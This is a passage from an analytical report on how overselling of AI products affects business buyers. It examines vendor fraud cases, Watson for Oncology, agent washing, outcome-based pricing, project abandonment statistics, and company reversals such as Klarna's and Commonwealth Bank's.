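A customer list is not reliable proof of quality either. iLearningEngines sold AI for business automation, and prosecutors accuse two of its former executives of fabricating "virtually all" of its customer relationships and revenue (Carrier Management, 2026). According to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026), GenesisAI told investors that it had as many as 25 "partnerships", though it had only tried to build a marketplace for AI products. A buyer learns more by choosing which existing customers to call than by reading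 a list of them.

Claims of very high accuracy need a large number of checked outputs to support them. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a generative product that summarised patients' records, and advertised fewer than one severe hallucination per 100,000 outputs. In 2024 it settled with the state of Texas over allegations that its accuracy claims were misleading. State of AI says the company paid no fine but accepted five years of disclosure requirements. If n checked outputs contain no severe errors, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe errors.

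### Watson for Oncology and MD Anderson

IBM's cancer products are an earlier example of overselling, though no regulator alleged fraud. After its Watson system beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, IBM promoted the technology as a way to help doctors choose treatments. Two projects followed, and later accounts often confuse them.

MD Anderson, a cancer hospital in Houston, began developing the Oncology Expert Advisor with IBM in 2012. By 2016 the tool had cost $62.1 million, not counting the hospital's own staff, and doctors were not using it in ordinary care. The University of Texas System's auditors criticised how the hospital had awarded and paid for the contracts. They stated that they had not assessed whether the technology worked, so the audit does not prove that IBM's Watson failed scientifically. The hospital had also moved to a new medical records system, and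 the tool had not been adapted to it.

IBM received about $39 million of the total, and PwC received about $21 million, largely for planning. Neither payment depended on whether the tool improved anyone's treatment. The failure was partly in purchasing, because the hospital kept extending the project. A buyer that commits a little more money at each stage may never ask whether it would still choose to start the project.

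IBM sold Watson for Oncology to hospitals around the world. It trained the product with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York. In 2018, Casey Ross and Ike Swetlitz reported in the medical news outlet STAT that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. According to the documents, the cause was training on a small number of invented cases instead of real patients' records. The known examples came from tests, and STAT did not report any harm to patients.

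IBM's evidence for Watson mostly measured its agreement with doctors. In the best-known study, by Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), Watson's recommendations matched those of a panel of Indian specialists in 93% of 638 breast cancer cases. A tool that agrees with the doctor doesn't change the treatment, so any medical benefit would have to come from the other 7% of cases, and the study could not show that Watson was right in those. Agreement might still be useful at a hospital without specialists, or if the tool saved time, but those claims need their own evidence.

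Buyers can learn little from a "specialised" label about whether they can check a product's claims. Watson for Oncology was specialised as a model and as a product, but its job was still very broad because it covered many cancers whose best treatments kept changing and differed between countries. Its success was also slow to measure, since doctors may need years to learn whether a treatment worked. The breast-screening software in the Swedish trial had a much narrower task, and researchers could compare its scores with later diagnoses.

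### Agent washing

Agent washing means selling an older kind of product, such as a chatbot or rule-based automation, as an AI agent. The research and advisory firm Gartner popularised the term in June 2025, when it estimated that only about 130 of the "thousands" of companies claiming to sell AI agents actually did.

Gartner's estimate of 130 companies was its own judgement. In its announcement, it did not list the companies, say how many it had examined or explain what test they had passed. The 130 would be 6.5% of the market if there were 2,000 vendors, and 2.6% if there were 5,000. The announcement also included a poll of 3,412 Gartner webinar attendees, but the poll was about their organisations' investments in agents and was not a basis for the estimate. Gartner sells advice on choosing technology, so it benefits when buyers think good vendors are hard to find.

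The problem Gartner described is real, even if its estimate is uncertain. "Agent" has no agreed definition, so a vendor can use the word loosely without saying anything plainly false. A strict definition might exclude some of the short-running agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed. The estimate is also dated, because models have improved so much since mid-2025 that a vendor can now build an agent with far less effort.

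A relabelled product can still earn a return, as O2's software robots did without any learned model. The buyer loses if it pays extra for abilities the product lacks, or gives the product work that needs them. An invoicing system that follows fixed rules may be cheaper and more predictable than an agent until a supplier sends an invoice in a new format. Buyers can test for this by trying the product on a few cases the vendor has not seen and counting how many it finishes without human help, including from the vendor's staff.

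### Who gains from high expectations

Vendors usually get paid before the buyer knows the return. A vendor that sells annual licences for each employee earns the same in the first year whether staff use the tool every day or never open it. The need for renewals discourages overselling to some extent, since an unhappy customer can leave, but it has less effect on a start-up that needs impressive sales this year to raise its next round of investment.

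Investors can increase that pressure. Suppose a company with $10 million in revenue would be worth five times its revenue as an outsourcing business and 20 times as an AI business. The AI label would add $150 million to its value, far more than it could gain from a few extra sales. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York accuses Saniger, who ran the shopping app Nate, of misleading investors about its AI (*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*). According to Nisli (2026), a founder's optimism becomes securities fraud when the AI label is fabricated.

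Consultancies earn fees for planning and running large programmes, so they have a reason to present weak results as a sign that the client needs more change. They may be right, and the American factory studies do suggest that preparation matters. But a client should be wary when the firm that identifies the problem also sells the solution, particularly if the firm is paid the same when the project fails.

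Executives at the buying company face similar temptations. A chief executive who announces an AI programme can please shareholders at once, while any disappointment may come under a successor. The manager who chose the tool often also reports on its success. Public companies take a legal risk if they exaggerate. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's head of enforcement has staff looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. An overoptimistic report to the board carries much less legal risk.

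### Paying for each resolved case

A buyer can protect itself by tying the vendor's pay to results. Intercom, which sells customer-service software, began pricing its Fin chatbot this way in 2023, charging $0.99 for each conversation the chatbot resolved. Other contracts might let the buyer cancel after a trial or hold back part of the price until the tool meets a target.

A hypothetical example shows how much risk this shifts. A support desk gets 10,000 requests a month, each costing $4 in staff time. The vendor forecasts that its chatbot will resolve 60% of them and offers to charge either a flat $6,000 a month or $1 per resolved request. Either way, the buyer pays $50,000 to connect the chatbot to the company's systems.

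| Requests the chatbot resolves | First-year gain, flat fee | First-year gain, $1 per resolved request |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as forecast | $166,000 | $166,000 |
| 10% | −$74,000 | −$14,000 |

The flat-fee and per-case contracts cost the same if the forecast is right. If the chatbot does badly, paying per case saves the buyer $60,000, but the buyer still loses money because it paid for the integration. A vendor that takes on this risk will probably charge more per case than it would under a flat fee.

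The contract's definition of "resolved" can matter more than the price. Intercom counted a conversation as resolved if the customer confirmed that the answer had helped, or left without asking for more help. Some of those who left had given up. At Alibaba, 38% of customers came back with the same problem within three days. If the same share of this chatbot's "resolved" customers came back and staff had to help them, the buyer's first-year gain would fall from $166,000 to about $57,000, while the vendor's income would stay the same.

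The vendor would also have a reason to make human staff harder to reach. The buyer can reduce both problems by paying only for cases in which the customer does not return within a week and by checking a random sample of resolved cases. The buyer should also find out how many of these requests a good help page would have answered for free.

Pricing like this suits single-job deployments, because both sides can count the cases. It would be hard to use for a general assistant, since the vendor and the buyer would have to agree on what a summarised meeting or a faster email was worth, and on whether the employee would have finished just as much without the assistant.

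## Effects of disappointed expectations on adoption and trust

A firm whose AI falls short of expectations can cancel the project, bring back the people it replaced, or keep paying and hope for better results. Firms did all three in 2025 and 2026, but overselling was not always the cause.

Few studies trace failures to what sellers claimed. A survey Gartner (2025) published in October comes closest. Among marketing-technology leaders who were piloting or using AI agents, 45% said vendors' agents did not deliver the business performance that the vendors' promises had led them to expect. Half of the leaders also said their own organisation was not technically ready for agents, so some may have blamed vendors for their own organisation's problems.

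### Counting abandoned projects

The best-known figure on abandoned projects comes from S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which reports that the share of companies dropping most of their AI projects before production rose from 17% to 42% in a year. S&P Global surveyed its 1,006 respondents in October and November 2024 and compared their answers with a survey from late 2023, so the 42% describes early generative AI projects, before most firms had agents. News reports, including Lazzaro's *‘AI fatigue’ is settling in as companies’ proofs of concept increasingly fail* (2025), wrongly dated the figure to 2025.

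Respondents estimated that their organisations abandoned an average of 46% of proofs of concept, or small trial versions, before production. Because that average is close to half, a moderate increase in it can move many companies past the 50% mark. If companies' answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, an average of 46% puts 42% of companies above half, as in the survey, and an average of 31% puts 17% there. On that assumption, the share of projects that a typical company abandoned rose by only about half, while the headline figure rose 2.5-fold.

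In the next wave of the survey, S&P Global (2026), respondents classed an average of 26% of initiatives as terminated, and 34% in energy and utilities. Abandonment may not have fallen from the earlier 46%, because the question changed and the new figure covers more than proofs of concept and includes initiatives too young to have failed. In energy and utilities, 37% of the past year's initiatives were running and delivering value, and firms had shut down 9% after deployment, so up to a fifth of deployed initiatives had already ended.

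Two news reports from June 2026 give rollback rates that seem to conflict. ANI's *AI Rollback* (2026) describes research by the company CambrianEdge.ai in which 18% of organisations had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives. Digital Journal's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* (2026) reports that 74% had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after deployment.

| Source | What it counts | Figure |
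|---|---|---|
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Companies that dropped most of their AI projects before production | 42% |
| S&P Global, late 2024 | Average share of proofs of concept dropped | 46% |
| S&P Global, 2026 | Average share of initiatives terminated | 26% |
| *AI Rollback* | Organisations that abandoned or rolled back initiatives | 18% |
| Digital Journal | Large enterprises that rolled back a customer-facing agent | 74% |

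A large share of companies can have at least one failed project even if each project is unlikely to fail. If each project has a 26% chance of ending early and a company runs five, the chance that at least one ends early is 1 − 0.74⁵, or 78%. Large enterprises run many projects, so most will have something to roll back. The 18% is harder to explain, although an organisation with one or two small projects has less to abandon.

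Cancelling a project can also be good management, and a firm that cancels none may not be checking its projects. *Banks cancel more AI projects before deployment as scrutiny of returns increases* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports findings by the IT services company Infosys that banks cancelled 33% more AI projects before deployment in late 2025 than in late 2024, and that 59% of the projects they deployed were delivering tangible value. Infosys attributes the increase in cancellations to stricter checks. If that is right, the banks were avoiding the cost of rolling out projects that would have failed.

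### What engineers blame

RAND's *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* gives the most detailed account of why AI projects fail. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers, each with at least five years' experience of building AI, and produced a list of causes. Writers often credit RAND with finding that 80% of AI projects fail, but RAND presents this figure as an estimate by others.

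According to ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*, interviewees named five reasons AI projects fail. Managers misunderstand or fail to explain the problem, the firm lacks the right data, staff chase the newest technology, the firm can't support the finished model, or the task is beyond what AI can do. In one example, business leaders asked for a model to set a product's price. They needed the price with the highest profit margin, but the technical team could easily have built a model to find the price that would sell the most units.

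Interviewees said that sales pitches had helped inflate leaders' expectations, and that many leaders expected a project to take weeks when it needed months or longer. Teams then delivered unfinished work. Some teams also had to use AI where a cheaper system with a few if-then rules could have captured the patterns in the data.

Engineers may be more willing to blame managers and salespeople than their own work, and interviews can't show how common each cause is. Stanford HAI's *Why corporate AI projects succeed or fail* describes how Arvind Karunakaran and two colleagues spent four years observing software developers inside a fashion company. They put more weight on how developers and other employees work together at the start. *'Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data'* (Hale, November 2026) reported that over half of firms had abandoned AI projects because of unclear goals, which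 is similar to RAND's first cause.

### Gartner's forecast for AI agents

In June 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that firms would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value and poor control of risks. The forecast period has a year left, and no survey has tracked how many of the projects that existed in June 2025 have survived.

Firms have not abandoned agents. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of respondents who were scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year at large organisations but stayed at 22% at smaller ones. In its State of AI Survey for 2026, Forrester found that 77% of AI decision-makers had at least one agentic application in production. Many of these applications may be simple, since ITPro's *Most enterprises are still unprepared to operationalize it* describes another 2026 Forrester report in which only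 a small minority of firms used agents operationally beyond what Forrester called "agentish" chatbots.

Growth like this is consistent with Gartner's forecast. A company that starts ten agent projects and cancels four has a 40% cancellation rate but still has more agents than before. Companies were already dropping 46% of their AI proofs of concept in 2024, so if the forecast is right, agents will have failed about as often as other AI projects.

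One of Gartner's arguments is now out of date. Its analyst Anushree Verma said models were not mature enough to pursue complex goals or follow detailed instructions over time, but agents have since rewritten programs of more than half a million lines. The arguments about cost and unclear value have held up better. In April, Gartner (2026) published a survey of 782 leaders of infrastructure and operations, the teams that run a company's computer systems. They said 28% of their AI use cases had fully succeeded and met expectations for return on investment, while 20% had failed outright. The other 52% presumably fell somewhere in between, and managers find such projects the hardest to cancel.

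### Three companies that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that a customer-service assistant it had built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. Klarna said this was two-thirds of its customer-service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time agents. It expected the assistant to improve profit by $40 million that year. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

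Klarna let customers choose a human agent again, but it also gave its AI assistant more to do. Many commentators took the change to mean that the company had given up on AI. In November 2025 Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved it $60 million. All these figures are Klarna's own, and it had a reason to look like an AI success because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, which it did in September 2025. Siemiatkowski, its chief executive, blamed Klarna's priorities rather than OpenAI's promises, so this is a case of a company overestimating its own project.

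Commonwealth Bank of Australia misjudged how much work an AI system had removed. In July 2025 it announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union said calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts, saying that its assessment had not adequately considered all relevant business issues and that the roles were not redundant.

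The bank's own figure should have prompted doubts. If a call takes ten minutes, 2,000 calls take 333 hours, the work of about nine people on a 38-hour week. To occupy 45 people, the calls would have to average 51 minutes. The bot had a single job and an obvious measure of success, but the bank counted calls and still made a poor decision about staffing. In general, job cuts are weak evidence of a return, since Gartner (2026) found them nearly as common at firms with poor returns from autonomous technology as at firms with higher ones.

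Salesforce both uses AI agents and sells them to other companies. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said AI agents had helped it reduce its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. In December, The Information reported that Salesforce executives had become less confident in large language models and were relying more on deterministic, or rule-based, automation. One customer, the home-security company Vivint, had instructed its Salesforce agent to send a satisfaction survey after each customer interaction. The agent sometimes failed to send the survey, so the companies added a fixed rule to send it.

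Salesforce changed the product's design but did not retreat from generative AI. It had already introduced Agent Script, a tool that lets customers set some of an agent's steps in advance and leave the rest to a language model. Its agent product was also growing quickly, with over $500 million in annualised revenue by late 2025. A language model is useful for working out what a customer wants, but a firm gains nothing from using one to determine each time whether to send a survey. Buyers who had expected one model to do everything now had to specify more of the process themselves, which adds to the cost.

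### Poor AI output passed to colleagues

Disappointing AI can also make employees trust each other less. The Harvard Business Review article *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues, 2025) defines "workslop" as AI-generated work that looks finished but lacks the substance to be useful. It saves the sender time but leaves the recipient to interpret, correct or redo it.

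The researchers, from the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University, surveyed 1,150 full-time American employees. About 40% said they had received workslop in the previous month, and they spent an average of nearly two hours on each incident. The researchers valued this at $186 a month for each affected person. For a company of 10,000 people, using the more precise share of 41%, the annual cost would be:

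10,000 × 0.41 × $186 × 12 ≈ $9.2 million

An office assistant that saved 3% of staff time, as in the earlier example, would save a firm of this size time worth $24 million a year before any losses. Workslop at the level reported in the survey would cancel out more than a third of that. A survey of users alone would not measure this loss.

The $9.2 million figure is a rough upper guess. Respondents had to remember how long they spent on each incident and judge whether a colleague had used AI, which they often could not know. People also sent each other useless reports before ChatGPT, and the survey did not measure how much of the problem was new. BetterUp sells coaching, so it benefits if companies believe they need better habits at work.

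About half of the recipients saw the sender as less creative, capable and reliable than before, and 42% saw them as less trustworthy. If employees act on these opinions, they may start checking work they used to accept. This extra work would be another drawback of AI that records of software use would not show.

### Trusting AI too much or too little

Software developers have come to trust AI less as they use it more. In Stack Overflow's annual survey for 2025, 46% of developers said they distrusted the accuracy of AI tools, up from 31% a year earlier, while the share who used or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84%. Lower trust need not mean disappointment, since it is sensible to distrust a tool that is often almost right. Developers' behaviour in 2026 also suggests that they rely on AI more than their survey answers indicate. METR's participants avoided tasks they might have to do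 without AI, and at the software company that doubled its code changes, people reviewed a much smaller share of the changes.

Lack of trust is more common at companies where more projects fail. S&P Global found that respondents with above-average failure rates were 36% more likely than the whole sample to name staff resistance as a concern. Resistance may have caused the failures, but staff who have seen several projects fail also have good reason to resist later ones.

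Employees may overlook an AI's mistakes and follow its bad advice, which psychologists call automation bias. Or they may notice a mistake and stop using the tool even though it is still better than the alternative, which is known as algorithm aversion.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested the first reaction on 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

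| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

The overall result depends on how often the AI is right. If p is that share, and a and b are the two success rates in a row of the table, then:

overall success = p × a + (1 − p) × b

If the AI's suggestions were right 95% of the time, inexperienced readers would get 77% of cases right and very experienced readers 80%. If only 70% of the suggestions were right, those figures would fall to 62% and 71%. Novices gained the most from AI in customer support, but they are also the least able to catch its errors, so a firm that gives them a weak tool may lose more than if it gave the same tool to experts.

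*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2023) reports an experiment that compared business consultants with and without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 worked faster and better on tasks that suited it, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer on a problem designed to mislead the model. Today's models might solve that problem, but workers who have seen a tool succeed many times still have little reason to expect its next failure.

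*Algorithm Aversion*, by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), is the classic evidence for the opposite reaction, in which people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Participants could earn money by accurately forecasting outcomes such as how well business-school applicants would do. They chose whether to use a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had first seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. They seemed to forgive human errors more easily.

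Abandoning software after one error can be expensive. Suppose the software's demand forecast is badly wrong in 10% of weeks and an experienced manager's is badly wrong in 20%. A firm that goes back to the manager's forecasts after the software's first bad week will have twice as many bad weeks. A buyer who expected perfection is probably more likely to do this, although the experiment did not vary participants' expectations. It also used simple statistical models, and people may judge a chatbot differently.

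In a follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. A firm could therefore let staff make small adjustments to keep them from abandoning a good forecasting tool. This would not reduce automation bias. To reduce that, a firm can occasionally plant errors and check whether reviewers catch them.

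### Why firms keep spending

Most firms plan to spend more on AI whatever their results so far. Between January and April 2026, Gartner (2026) surveyed 1,303 people at companies with at least $50 million in revenue, and 85% of the department leaders planned to raise AI spending that year. They had allocated an average of 12% of their 2025 budgets to AI. At about 11% of organisations, the respondent did not know what their department had spent.

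Results have been much rarer than plans. *‘Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point’* (Kelly, October 2026) reported Gartner research in which just 3% of organisations had achieved their "desired cost savings" through productivity gains. More than a third of AI projects had gone over budget. The article's headline omits the word "desired" and says that 3% of companies have recorded cost savings. A company that aimed to save $1 million and saved $800,000 would miss Gartner's test but still have recorded savings, as did about a quarter of the chief executives PwC surveyed. A month later, *Why HR may be the bottleneck and the fix* (Stoller, 2026) also gave a figure of 3%, but this was the share of big companies' AI projects that reported cost savings or new revenue.

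Some buyers probably keep spending because the AI works. Hale (2026), in *'The progress is real'*, describes a November Deloitte report in which some firms were finally seeing a return, though they did not know what had produced it. But if measured returns drove spending in general, most firms would have measured them. Sugue (2026), in *Enterprises report AI maturity but struggle to show ROI*, reports that in a survey of 500 technical decision-makers by the data-management company Komprise, on average only 28% had quantified their return. The share was highest in customer service (38%), where cases are easy to count, and lowest for operational savings (21%).

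Fear of falling behind is another possible motive. Mousicos (2025), in *CEOs Will Keep Spending On AI Despite Poor Returns*, reports that chief executives planned to go "all-in" despite patchy results. A chief executive may reasonably think that wasting 2% of the budget is a smaller risk than losing the business to a competitor. But this approach requires patience, which few firms have. In Forrester's *Three Questions That Will Define AI In 2026*, nearly half of decision-makers expected AI to pay back within a year, and only 14% committed to a three-year horizon. Many buyers are likely to be disappointed again, since respondents in energy and utilities expected only 43% of their projects to reach a return within 12 months.

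The third motive is sunk cost, which leads firms to continue a project because they have already spent money on it. A firm that continues a losing project isn't always making this mistake. Suppose a firm has spent $1 million on a system that doesn't work yet, and could finish it for another $200,000 to gain $300,000. The whole project would have an ROI of minus 75%, but the additional $200,000 would return 50%, so the firm should finish. If finishing would bring in only $150,000, the firm should stop, and the most likely reason for continuing would be reluctance to admit the loss.

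Surveys of spending plans can't separate these motives, because they rarely follow individual projects. They also don't show when disappointed firms stop buying, because new buyers or heavier users can still push total spending up. Models have also improved so much that a firm disappointed in 2024 that buys again in 2026 is, in effect, buying a different product.

Forrester predicted that companies would delay a quarter of their planned 2026 AI spending until 2027. In Milligan's *Verdantix 2025 Global AI Survey* of 352 AI and IT leaders at large companies, more than half expected their AI budgets to grow by only 1% to 9% in 2026, and 26% expected no change. By June 2026, however, S&P Global's *The AI and labor landscape 2026* (2026) found adoption and planned investment rising in every region and sector it tracked.

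The evidence from suppliers' sales is more mixed. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly, and its revenue in the third quarter was almost three times what it was a year earlier. Two flat months do not show that businesses are turning away from AI, because much of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and its business customers can move to Anthropic or Google without spending less. But the figure is a useful check on surveys in which nearly everyone plans to spend more, because it reflects what customers actually spend.

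### Signs of a turn to narrower uses

Disappointed buyers seem to be choosing more specific jobs for AI. In a survey for the first half of 2026, Futurum, a technology research firm, found that interest in using generative AI for overall workflow efficiency had fallen by six percentage points in six months, while interest in targeted uses, such as writing documentation and speeding up coding, had grown. Constellation Research's *Here’s what we learned about AI projects from enterprise buyers so far*, based on 67 articles about buyers, found value mostly in internal processes such as forecasting, scheduling and maintenance. Predictive AI did these jobs long before ChatGPT. Firms that agree to discuss their projects are also likely to have had good results.

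Firms could make this change with the general assistants they already have. The evidence is therefore about single-job deployments and gives little reason to think specialised models or products are replacing general ones.

In late 2024, 20% of S&P Global's respondents had fully integrated rule-based automation, and 36% expected to have done so a year later. S&P Global linked this interest to falling confidence in the accuracy of generative AI. In the next wave of the survey, only 24% of energy and utility companies had fully integrated rule-based AI, compared with 35% for generative AI and 27% for agents. These figures cover only one sector, but its companies had not retreated to simpler technology after their failures. They had designed about a quarter of their newly funded AI projects to run without any human intervention.

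Other buyers have been more careful about autonomy. Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business software in May and June 2025 and found that 75% were piloting or deploying some form of agent, but only 15% were considering fully autonomous ones. ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* predicts that the agents most likely to survive will have a clear workflow, a named owner and a result that the firm can measure. Researchers could test this by recording these features when projects start and checking which projects are still running two years later. They would also need to check whether the surviving projects earned more, because a named owner can defend a project even when it loses money.
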